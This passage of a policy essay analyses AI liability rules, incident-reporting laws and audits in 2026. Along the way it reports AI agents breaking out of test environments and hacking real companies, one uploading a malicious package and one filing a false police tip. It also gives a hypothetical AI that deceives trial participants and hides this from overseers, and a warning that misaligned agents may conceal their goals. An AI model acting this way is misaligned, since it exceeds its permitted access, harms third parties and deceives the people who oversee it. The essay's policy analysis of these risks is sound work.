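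The example allows a rough estimate of how much evidence would help. At a 30% chance of superintelligence, the best policy is the triggered rule, with an expected loss of 22. A government that knew which future was coming would choose reporting in a normal future and a halt if superintelligence were coming, so its expected loss would be 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 30 = 14.6. Perfect evidence would therefore reduce the expected loss by up to 7.4 points, provided it arrived while the government could still act on it. Some choices make it impossible to act on later evidence. For example, once a company publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, no government can withdraw it after learning that it is dangerous.

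## Liability for harm caused by AI

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Most claims against AI companies come under tort law, the part of civil law that lets injured people sue for compensation. Liability appeals to governments that can't tell which forecast of AI progress is right, because courts assess the damage after it happens and legislators don't have to predict it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, prefer existing liability law to new rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Law professor Gabriel Weil, who worries about AI catastrophes, also wants liability at the center of AI policy, but in a much stronger form than courts apply now (Weil, 2024, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*).

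### From an accident to a change in behavior

Suppose a medical supplier tells an AI agent to find out what hospitals pay its competitors. The agent breaks into a hospital's computers and deletes its appointment records, costing the hospital $5 million. The hospital can sue the supplier that deployed the agent, the developer that trained the model, or both.

A hospital that sues over harm caused by AI usually has to prove that the defendant was careless or that the product was defective. It also has to prove that the carelessness or defect caused its loss, meaning that the loss would not have happened otherwise and is not too remote a consequence. If it succeeds, the court awards compensatory damages, which should restore the hospital to its position before the loss.

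Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial incentive for developers to look for risks and build protections before release. Without liability, a hospital, for example, pays for a risk that the developer created, which economists call a negative externality. Weil considers this externality the core problem with frontier AI.

If a developer expects a 10% chance each year of an accident that causes 5 million dollars in damage, and a monitoring system costing 200,000 dollars a year would lower that chance to 4%, the system would reduce expected annual damage from 500,000 dollars to 200,000. That saves more than the system costs. But a developer that never expected to pay damages would do better financially without the system.

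### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. US judges sometimes decide what counts as reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. By that test, leaving out the monitoring system is negligent. But a developer that installs it owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so the hospital bears the remaining $200,000 of expected damage.

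Product liability concerns the product more than the company's conduct. A claimant typically argues that a safer design was available or that the maker failed to warn about a danger. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026) as a model bill for US states. The bill notes that product liability rules developed around physical goods and have given inconsistent results for software. An engineer can point to the bad weld in a ladder, but can't easily identify the part of a neural network that led an AI agent to break into a hospital's computer systems.

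Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities the law treats as "abnormally dangerous". In the hospital example, a strictly liable developer would still buy the monitoring system, but would also pay for the remaining 200,000 dollars of expected damage. It would therefore gain from inventing new precautions, and it might not release an agent whose profits don't cover the cost of its accidents.

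Weil emphasizes new precautions because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, and a negligence standard requires only established practices. Strict liability should also be easier to apply, because courts wouldn't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

One objection to making developers pay for all the harm their products cause is that they don't receive all the benefits. If a medical model saves lives but earns its developer little, full liability could keep it off the market even if its benefits outweigh its harms. Weil would subsidize the benefits directly and still charge for the harm. That is sound in principle, but a government would have to work out which AI products deserve subsidies.

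### Why liability seems neutral between forecasts

Let $p$ be the yearly probability of an accident and $H$ the harm it would do. Under strict liability with full compensation, the developer's expected bill is

$$pH,$$

which is also the expected harm to everyone else. If AI causes only ordinary accidents, the bill stays small. If AI becomes far more dangerous, the bill grows with the danger, and the legislature doesn't have to pass another law. The developer still has to forecast its own risks, but it knows more about its models than a legislature does and it loses money if it underestimates them.

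A tax on AI risk would be harder to design. Governments can tax carbon dioxide because they can estimate how much climate damage each ton adds, even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil thinks AI is closer to the opposite case, because it is hard to estimate how much risk a developer's decision adds but easier to trace an actual harm to the companies that built and used the system.

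A skeptic can accept even strict liability for catastrophes without giving up much. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), another model bill, would make frontier developers strictly liable only for catastrophic harm from their models. If such harm never happens, courts will award no damages under the law, although companies may still spend money on lawyers and insurance.

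### When the harm is larger than the company

A company can't pay more than it has. If $A$ is the value of its assets and insurance, its expected bill is only

$$p\min(H, A).$$

Suppose an AI system has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing 10 trillion dollars of harm. The expected cost is 1 billion dollars a year, but a company worth 1 trillion dollars faces at most 100 million of it. A measure that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by 500 million dollars a year, but the company's expected loss by only 50 million. If the measure cost 60 million a year, a company that cared only about its own money would not buy it.

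The company's incentive to limit the damage is even weaker. Cutting the harm from 10 trillion dollars to 2 trillion, without changing its probability, would be worth 800 million dollars a year to the public and nothing to the company, which would go bankrupt either way. Weil makes the same point in a Noema essay about a company whose system kills a million people.

Even the 100 million figure is probably too high, because the company's value would probably collapse before a court could rule. Weil also notes that a large enough disaster could stop the legal system from functioning. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. If that is right, ordinary liability barely affects the risks that matter most on the transformative view.

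Small companies reach their limit much sooner. The table compares the trillion-dollar company with a startup worth 10 million dollars, neither of them insured.

| Yearly risk | Expected harm (dollars) | Expected bill for the large company | Expected bill for the startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 50 million | 5 million | 5 million | 1 million |
| 1-in-1,000 chance of 100 billion | 100 million | 100 million | 10,000 |
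| 1-in-10,000 chance of 10 trillion | 1 billion | 100 million | 1,000 |

The startup has too little reason to be careful even about the first risk, which could easily arise if AI stays a normal technology.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging companies for catastrophic risk while they can still pay. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages on top of what compensates the victims.

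Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer 100,000 dollars of harm, or 10 million in total. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing 1 trillion dollars. The expected cost of that risk is 2 billion dollars, which is divided among the hundred participants, so each receives 20 million in punitive damages.

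That is 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple would satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness, which claimants could rarely prove against an AI developer. Weil points out that state courts and legislatures could drop the malice requirement, but they can't simply remove a constitutional limit.

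Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for one claimant's share:

$$S = N \times \frac{C_P}{C_T} \times \frac{E_P}{E_A}.$$

Here $N$ is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, $C_P$ is the claimant's compensatory damages, and $C_T$ is the total compensable harm the company's conduct could have been expected to cause. $E_P$ measures how closely the claimant's kind of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halve such injuries also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. $E_A$ is the average of this measure across all the compensable harms.

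The penalty depends heavily on whether $C_T$ is the expected harm or the harm that occurred. If the clinical trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong, a 2-billion-dollar penalty would cost the developer 200 million on average. To make the average cost 2 billion, the penalty has to be 20 billion. The formula gives 20 billion if $C_T$ is the expected 1 million dollars of injuries, but not if it is the 10 million that occurred. Weil defines $C_T$ as expected harm but then suggests estimating it from the harm the system has done, which would remove the adjustment for the probability of harm.

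Larger penalties can run into the company's asset limit again. If near misses happen with yearly probability $q$, the penalty for each must be about $pH/q$. The company can pay this only if

$$\frac{q}{p} \ge \frac{H}{A}.$$

In the 10-trillion-dollar example, near misses have to be at least ten times as likely as the catastrophe. For a harm of 1,000 trillion dollars, they would have to be a thousand times as likely. Weil's remedy therefore works best if AI systems have small failures long before a large one. In 2026 several models broke into real companies' systems during tests, so at least some dangerous behavior appears early.

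Weil concedes that the remedy works badly if warnings are unlikely but sees no strong reason to think they are, though others do. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that highly capable, misaligned agents could conceal their goals to avoid being caught. Such a system might give no warning.

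Companies could also prevent the warnings without preventing the catastrophe, for example by training a model to avoid only the kinds of harm that lead to lawsuits. Weil acknowledges this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and relies on the $E_P$ term to address it. Under the formula, a measure that reduces small harms but not $N$ leaves expected punitive damages unchanged. This approach fails if the company eliminates the small harms entirely, because then nobody has grounds to sue.

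Finally, somebody has to estimate $N$. Weil suggests that evaluators estimate, for each route to catastrophe, whether the model could follow it, how likely it would be to do so, and how much harm would result. Experts would then argue about these estimates before a jury. A jury that believed the skeptics would put $N$ near zero, and one that believed their opponents might put it in the billions, so the dispute over forecasts would move to the courtroom.

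Weil replies that every safety policy rests on some estimate of risk, and that a jury at least knows how a particular system failed. But Weil's method lets evaluators use the failure only to choose which routes to harm to study. They may not raise their probability estimates because of it, since the developer couldn't have known about it when deploying the system. Knowing how the system failed therefore gives a jury less of an advantage over a regulator than Weil's reply suggests.

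### Compulsory insurance

Weil also proposes that legislatures require liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company would have to pay a premium as soon as it deployed a model, even if its managers ignored the prospect of a lawsuit. It could deploy the model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough capital instead.

In the 10-trillion-dollar example, each extra trillion dollars of cover would cost at least 100 million dollars a year. Making the company bear the full billion dollars of expected harm would take 9 trillion dollars of cover on top of its own assets, more than any insurer could pay out. A requirement that large would amount to a ban, while a smaller one would leave much of the harm uncovered. The legislature also has to decide which capabilities are dangerous, and Weil admits that the scheme is partly regulation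 in advance.

Insurers also have little to base a price on. They set car premiums using millions of past crashes, but no AI catastrophe has happened yet. Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* describes how AI models fail in unpredictable ways, which makes it hard to judge foreseeability and causation. Insurance seems much more promising for ordinary accidents. If the startup in the table had to buy 40 million dollars of cover, a fairly priced policy would make it face the full 5 million dollars of expected harm from the first risk.

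Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who suggested the US nuclear industry as a model. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited nuclear operators' liability, required insurance up to the limit and left the public to bear any losses beyond it. Weil objects that regulators know how to make reactors safe but not advanced AI, so developers should carry the risk of catastrophe themselves.

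However, companies can't pay damages beyond the value of their assets. A cap set above what a company could pay would barely change its incentives, and compulsory insurance would at least guarantee victims some money. Weil's objection is stronger against a low cap, which would protect companies from damages they could afford.

### What liability costs if AI stays normal

If the skeptics about superintelligence are right, most defendants can pay for most accidents with some help from insurers. The main problems are then the cost of lawsuits, which is proportionally higher for smaller companies, and the difficulty of proving a claim.

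In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who argues that different liability rules in each state would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. Ball, a former White House adviser who drafted a federal AI statute in 2025, worried similarly about state rules on how developers design and release models, but would have left ordinary tort law to the states. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball concedes that liability advocates have a point and questions whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all the risks of AI systems.

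The Future of Life Institute has proposed a bill that would impose strict liability for AI catastrophes but exempt startups, university researchers, deployers and users. These exemptions do little to weaken the bill as long as only a few large companies can build models capable of catastrophe. If startups could build them too, the bill would exempt the companies with the least to lose.

Once someone downloads an open-weight model, its developer can't monitor its use, fix it or recall it. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a bioweapon with a modified version of one of its open models. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm from uses it can't stop and earns nothing from, so it might well stop publishing its models. If AI is a normal technology, this could be the biggest drawback of strict liability, because researchers and small companies would lose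 tools they rely on. They would lose less under a negligence standard limited to what the developer could reasonably do before release.

The other difficulty is proving causation. If victims can do so in only a share $s$ of valid cases, the developer's expected liability falls to $spH$. If that share is one in five, the developer pays on average for a fifth of the harm, even if it could afford to pay for all of it. Strict liability doesn't solve this, because victims no longer have to prove fault but must still prove causation.

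In the hospital example, the supplier wrote the instruction, the developer trained the model, another company may have written the software that connected it to the internet, and the hospital may have left a password exposed. The logs that would show what happened probably belong to the defendants. For ordinary accidents, better access to evidence could help victims more than changing from negligence to strict liability.

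### The law at the end of 2026

Existing US law leaves it unclear who is liable when an agent does something nobody intended. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, and in the hospital example neither company intended a break-in. Stanciuc reports that Weil told Bloomberg an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more hopeful about civil claims. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he told the Senate subcommittee state tort law is flexible enough to cover AI, but he also recommended strict liability for developers.

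Support for liability in Washington is weaker than it looks. A federal framework described by The Fulcrum said developers shouldn't be responsible when third parties misuse their tools and Congress should avoid open-ended liability. By October the administration was relying on liability to keep AI safe, but legal experts interviewed for *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) doubted that existing law was strong enough. Bessent wants liability instead of new rules, while Weil wants new rules that strengthen liability.

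Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act to close the liability gap over intent. The bill, described in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), would impose criminal and civil liability on an operator who knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would face the same liability if it failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The developer standard is close to negligence, so a hacked hospital would still lose against a developer that had taken reasonable precautions.

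A third party harmed by an AI system would probably win a suit against its developer under the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the bill as a discussion draft on October 7, 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the bill's purpose as making it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

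An earlier proposal, the AI LEAD Act from Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill would make claims easier to prove by letting courts infer in some cases that a design defect caused the harm. Companies that deploy AI could ask a court to dismiss claims against them if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). If the developer is bankrupt, a victim might therefore still be able to sue the company that deployed the system.

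Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were also discussing a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, but had not published a text. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and block unsafe models. Because an official could enforce this duty before any harm occurred, it wouldn't depend on what a company could pay afterwards. But the official would have to judge which catastrophes are plausible enough to guard against, which makes the duty less neutral than liability.

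European law is further along. *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined* explains that the EU's new Product Liability Directive classes software and AI as products and makes companies strictly liable for defects in them. Member states must implement it by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date.

Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which protects some open-weight developers. Only individuals can claim, so the directive would help an injured patient but not the hospital.

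The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims based on fault easier to prove. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault, including one by the hospital, therefore still depend on each country's own law.

So far, courts have ruled more on whether people can sue over chatbots than on who must pay. In Garcia v. Character.AI, a mother sued the developer of a chatbot after her son's suicide. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court let the product liability claim proceed because the app could count as a product and the claim concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death.

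Judges disagree about how far warnings protect a company. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling from June 2026 that held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the defense that users can check the answers. In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia dismissed a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI over a false ChatGPT answer, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong.

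### The four questions applied to liability

If the skeptics are right that superintelligence is not achievable, liability is still useful because it compensates victims and gives developers a reason to prevent accidents. Negligence and product liability achieve much of this at modest cost. Strict liability adds an incentive to find new precautions, but it puts open-weight developers at risk.

If superintelligence is achievable, liability alone does little to reduce the largest harms. It resembles incident reporting in the earlier example, which lowered the loss from superintelligence only modestly. Adding punitive damages could reduce these harms further, but only if near misses are common enough and judges accept awards that are very large multiples of compensatory damages.

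A mistaken court judgment usually does less damage than a mistaken regulation, because it affects one company at first and a higher court can overturn it. A mistaken statute is harder to undo, especially if strict liability has already driven developers to stop publishing open models. The worst error would be to rely on liability instead of prevention and then find that the harm was too large for anyone to pay for. Weil, the strongest advocate of liability here, wants other measures to fill the gaps it leaves.

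Lawsuits also produce evidence, because courts can force companies to hand over internal documents. But cases take years, and settlements often keep what the parties learned private. Insurance premiums could give a faster signal if insurers published them, since a rising price for the same cover would suggest that insurers think the risk has grown. Liability law doesn't ban any AI systems, so a government can add stricter rules later, but those rules would come too late for open-weight models that are already public.

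## Incident reporting and outside audits

Incident reporting rules get evidence to the government faster than lawsuits do, because developers must report certain failures within days or weeks. By December 2026, three US states and the European Union had such rules for frontier AI, and members of Congress had proposed two federal ones.

In the illustrative example, incident reporting did better than doing nothing in both futures, but a real law can do as well only if it covers the right events. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke into another company's systems during a test, and California officials concluded that the state's new reporting law didn't apply.

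### The path of a report

Suppose the AI agent that broke into the hospital's computers also stopped an infusion pump and injured a patient. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, makes the model's developer responsible for reporting the incident. The deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so it may never start if the developer keeps poor logs and doesn't find out what happened.

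The developer's lawyers then compare the event with SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident". The closest match is loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury. The law doesn't define loss of control, and the lawyers could argue that the agent was only following the supplier's instruction to find prices.

If they decide that the event qualifies, the developer has 15 days to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report, which could be a single paragraph, has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause or tell the hospital.

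The office must review the report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand logs or question engineers. The public can't obtain the report through a records request. According to CalMatters (2025), even the versions that legislators receive may omit whatever the company considers a trade secret. From January 2027, the office will also produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymized and combined.

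### Deadlines and penalties

New York and Illinois based their laws on California's. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027 in the form set by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also takes effect that month.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which several large developers have signed, sets deadlines for these reports: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and fifteen for other serious harm.

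Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House. He describes the bill as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS.

| Rule | First report due | Recipient | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | 1 million dollars per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 million dollars, then 3 million for later violations |
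| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | The same |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | 7 days after the developer knows or reasonably believes that the event occurred | Secretary of Commerce | 2 million dollars, with each day a separate offense |

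The New York and Illinois deadlines start once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred, so a company gains less by dragging out its internal investigation. All three states require every frontier developer to report, but the fines for not reporting apply only to companies with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. For the smallest of these companies, a 1 million dollar fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be about 3%.

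The other federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It counts a developer as large if, over three years, the developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A heavily funded startup that earns little could therefore count as large under this bill but escape fines under the state laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to committee on July 23. Both federal bills lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

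### Why California's law did not cover the OpenAI break-in

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The state said the event didn't meet SB 53's threshold. SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and this results in death or bodily injury;
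- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behavior, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The break-in nearly fit the loss-of-control category, since the model was operating where OpenAI had not meant it to. But the category covers only loss of control "causing death or bodily injury," and nobody was hurt.

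The conduct is of a kind that fits the catastrophic-risk category, since the law's definition mentions cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight. But the definition also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The state evidently didn't read the law to cover a smaller harm when the risk behind it was that large, though one could argue that it does.

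Only the deception category can apply without any harm, but it requires the model to deceive its own developer, and hacking a third party doesn't meet that requirement. The category has an exception for tests, but it covers only tests designed to bring out deception, so the fact that OpenAI was running an evaluation is not enough on its own for the exception to apply.

California chose this wording deliberately. A State Assembly analysis lists an amendment to the bill that limits some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. The type of harm required is also inconsistent, since SB 53's whistleblower chapter covers the theft of model weights if it damages property, while the reporting chapter covers it only if it injures or kills someone.

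New York narrowed its law in the same way. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original version of the RAISE Act, would have required a developer to report a model that acted on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of its controls, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The OpenAI break-in would probably have met that test. The original fines were also ten times as high as those in the amended law. The legislature then repealed this text and adopted California's definition, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as aligning the act with California law.

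The table shows how each text would treat a break-in by a model under test that injures nobody and does modest damage.

| Text | Deciding words | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | Loss of control "causing death or bodily injury" | No |
| Original RAISE Act | Autonomous behavior or failed controls that show increased risk | Probably |
| FRONTIER Act | "Loss of control", with no injury required | Probably |
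| AI Incident Reporting Act | An attempt to obtain unauthorized access to systems | Probably, unless the exception for tests applies |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks | Probably, if the breach is serious |

The AI Incident Reporting Act excludes behavior that arises solely in a test designed to elicit it and isn't indicative of what the model would do in ordinary use. A company could say that a hacking test is designed to elicit hacking, but if its model attacks a real company, it will have a hard time showing that the second condition is met.

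Under another of the bill's categories, developers would have to report evidence that a model can automate or greatly speed up AI research, the capability that matters most on the transformative view. But the bill limits this to what a model does "when unprompted". AI companies deliberately assign research to their models, so the requirement may not cover the most important cases.

### What Anthropic disclosed, and when

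Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

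Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. This was reassuring to its readers, but it also means that SB 53's deception category couldn't apply. The law doesn't cover a model that breaks into a company openly, however recklessly, unless it hurts someone.

These voluntary disclosures gave the public far more detail than a report under SB 53 would have, so a skeptic about regulation could reasonably conclude that companies will publish such things without being required to. But Anthropic chose what to publish and when, and a company with more to hide could have chosen differently.

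In October Anthropic reported that its models had taken further unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by government agencies. In July one of its smaller models had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it did little damage. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

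A shorter legal deadline might not have helped, even under a definition that covered the tip. Every deadline in the table of rules starts when the developer learns something, so the time before Anthropic noticed the tip wouldn't count. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents, but it sets no standard for how good their monitoring must be. None of the three state laws requires a developer to tell the victim. For the Philadelphia police, as for the hospital, a prompt message from the developer would have been more useful than a confidential report to an emergency agency.

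### Why a mass-casualty definition depends on a forecast

If AI stays a normal technology, it will cause fraud, broken software and some injuries, but perhaps never an accident that kills 50 people. In that case, a law that requires companies to report little besides such accidents will cost them some money, and the government will learn almost nothing from it. Such a law is useful mainly if catastrophes are coming, and even then it gives poor warning, because the first report may arrive after the first catastrophe.

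An empty file also gives little reassurance. If reportable events happen independently at an average rate of $r$ a year, the chance of receiving no reports in $T$ years is

$$e^{-rT}.$$

Suppose AI disasters happen on average once every fifty years, and near misses, including those that hurt nobody, happen a hundred times as often. A government file that records only disasters would have a 94% chance of staying empty for three years. If disasters and near misses were both a hundred times rarer, that chance would be 99.9%, so the government could hardly tell the two cases apart. A file that records only near misses would have a 0.25% chance of staying empty over the same period in the more dangerous case and a 94% chance in the safer one.

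The rates are invented, and the comparison assumes that near misses become rarer along with disasters. That assumption may fail if misaligned agents conceal their goals, as Hobbhahn warns they might. But developers don't have to settle that question before they report near misses. A skeptic who treats a break-in as a security failure to fix needs the same report as a believer in superintelligence who treats it as a sign that developers are losing control.

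The AI Incident Reporting Act has a near-miss clause, which would require a developer to report a situation in which a serious incident was reasonably likely and only luck, or somebody outside the company, prevented it. The clause doesn't apply if the developer's own safeguards stopped the incident. This exemption would keep the number of reports down, but the government wouldn't learn how often the safeguards come close to failing.

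### How aviation learns from near misses

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning on to other airlines.

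The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send in accounts of anything that seemed unsafe. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for the system, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess to their regulator. NASA's analysts remove names before adding a report to a public database, and they send out alerts about urgent hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

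Federal rules also require airlines to notify accident investigators immediately of certain events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, whether or not anyone was hurt. An AI law could similarly require immediate reports of listed events, such as a model gaining access to computers outside its test environment. Nobody would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe before deciding whether to report.

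Such a system could have helped the AI industry in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic traced its own cases to tests that had accidentally been connected to the internet. If the first company to find such a fault had quickly warned the others, they could have checked their own test environments.

Aviation is an imperfect model for AI incident reporting. NASA can protect a pilot's identity among hundreds of thousands of others, but only a few companies build frontier models, and a description of the failure would often identify the developer. Pilots also have a strong personal reason to prevent crashes, while an AI company's managers may have more to lose from a report than from the incident.

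### Published safety frameworks

A government that receives only what companies choose to send needs a way to check it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework describing how they test for and respond to catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains that companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and lets government bodies verify their claims.

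In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated its hacking ability as high. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It said the safeguards applied only when a model had both high hacking ability and the ability to act independently over long periods, and it believed this model lacked the second. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

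OpenAI's reply may be correct, but it shows how weak a self-written standard can be. A company that makes precise promises can be caught breaking them, so SB 53 gives it a reason to write vague ones. Only the state attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, so a watchdog can do little except complain. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would make it harder for a company to weaken its duties by editing its own framework.

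### Audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor may see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can prohibit copying and require the auditor to read documents on the premises.

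The audit covers the part of the law on safety frameworks and transparency. Incident reporting is in another part, so the auditor has no explicit duty to look for incidents the developer failed to report. The auditor might still come across some, because a framework has to describe how the developer identifies incidents, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the findings within 30 days, and the state also receives the redacted copy.

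An annual audit starting in 2028 makes sense if AI develops slowly, but Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, before the first audit.

The federal FRONTIER Act would go further, requiring a yearly compliance audit for large developers and, for very large ones, an additional assessment by a federally licensed organization. The compliance auditor would check whether the company did what it promised, which people can determine without agreeing about superintelligence. The licensed organization would judge whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough, which the bill defines as whether a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. This requires estimating how likely a catastrophe is, so the assessment would depend on disputed forecasts.

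Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's broad name for AI. According to a Reuters report from December, the minimum standards for internal controls that the auditors will apply are due a month later, by January 31, 2027. The commitments are voluntary, so the White House can do little if a company misses the deadline.

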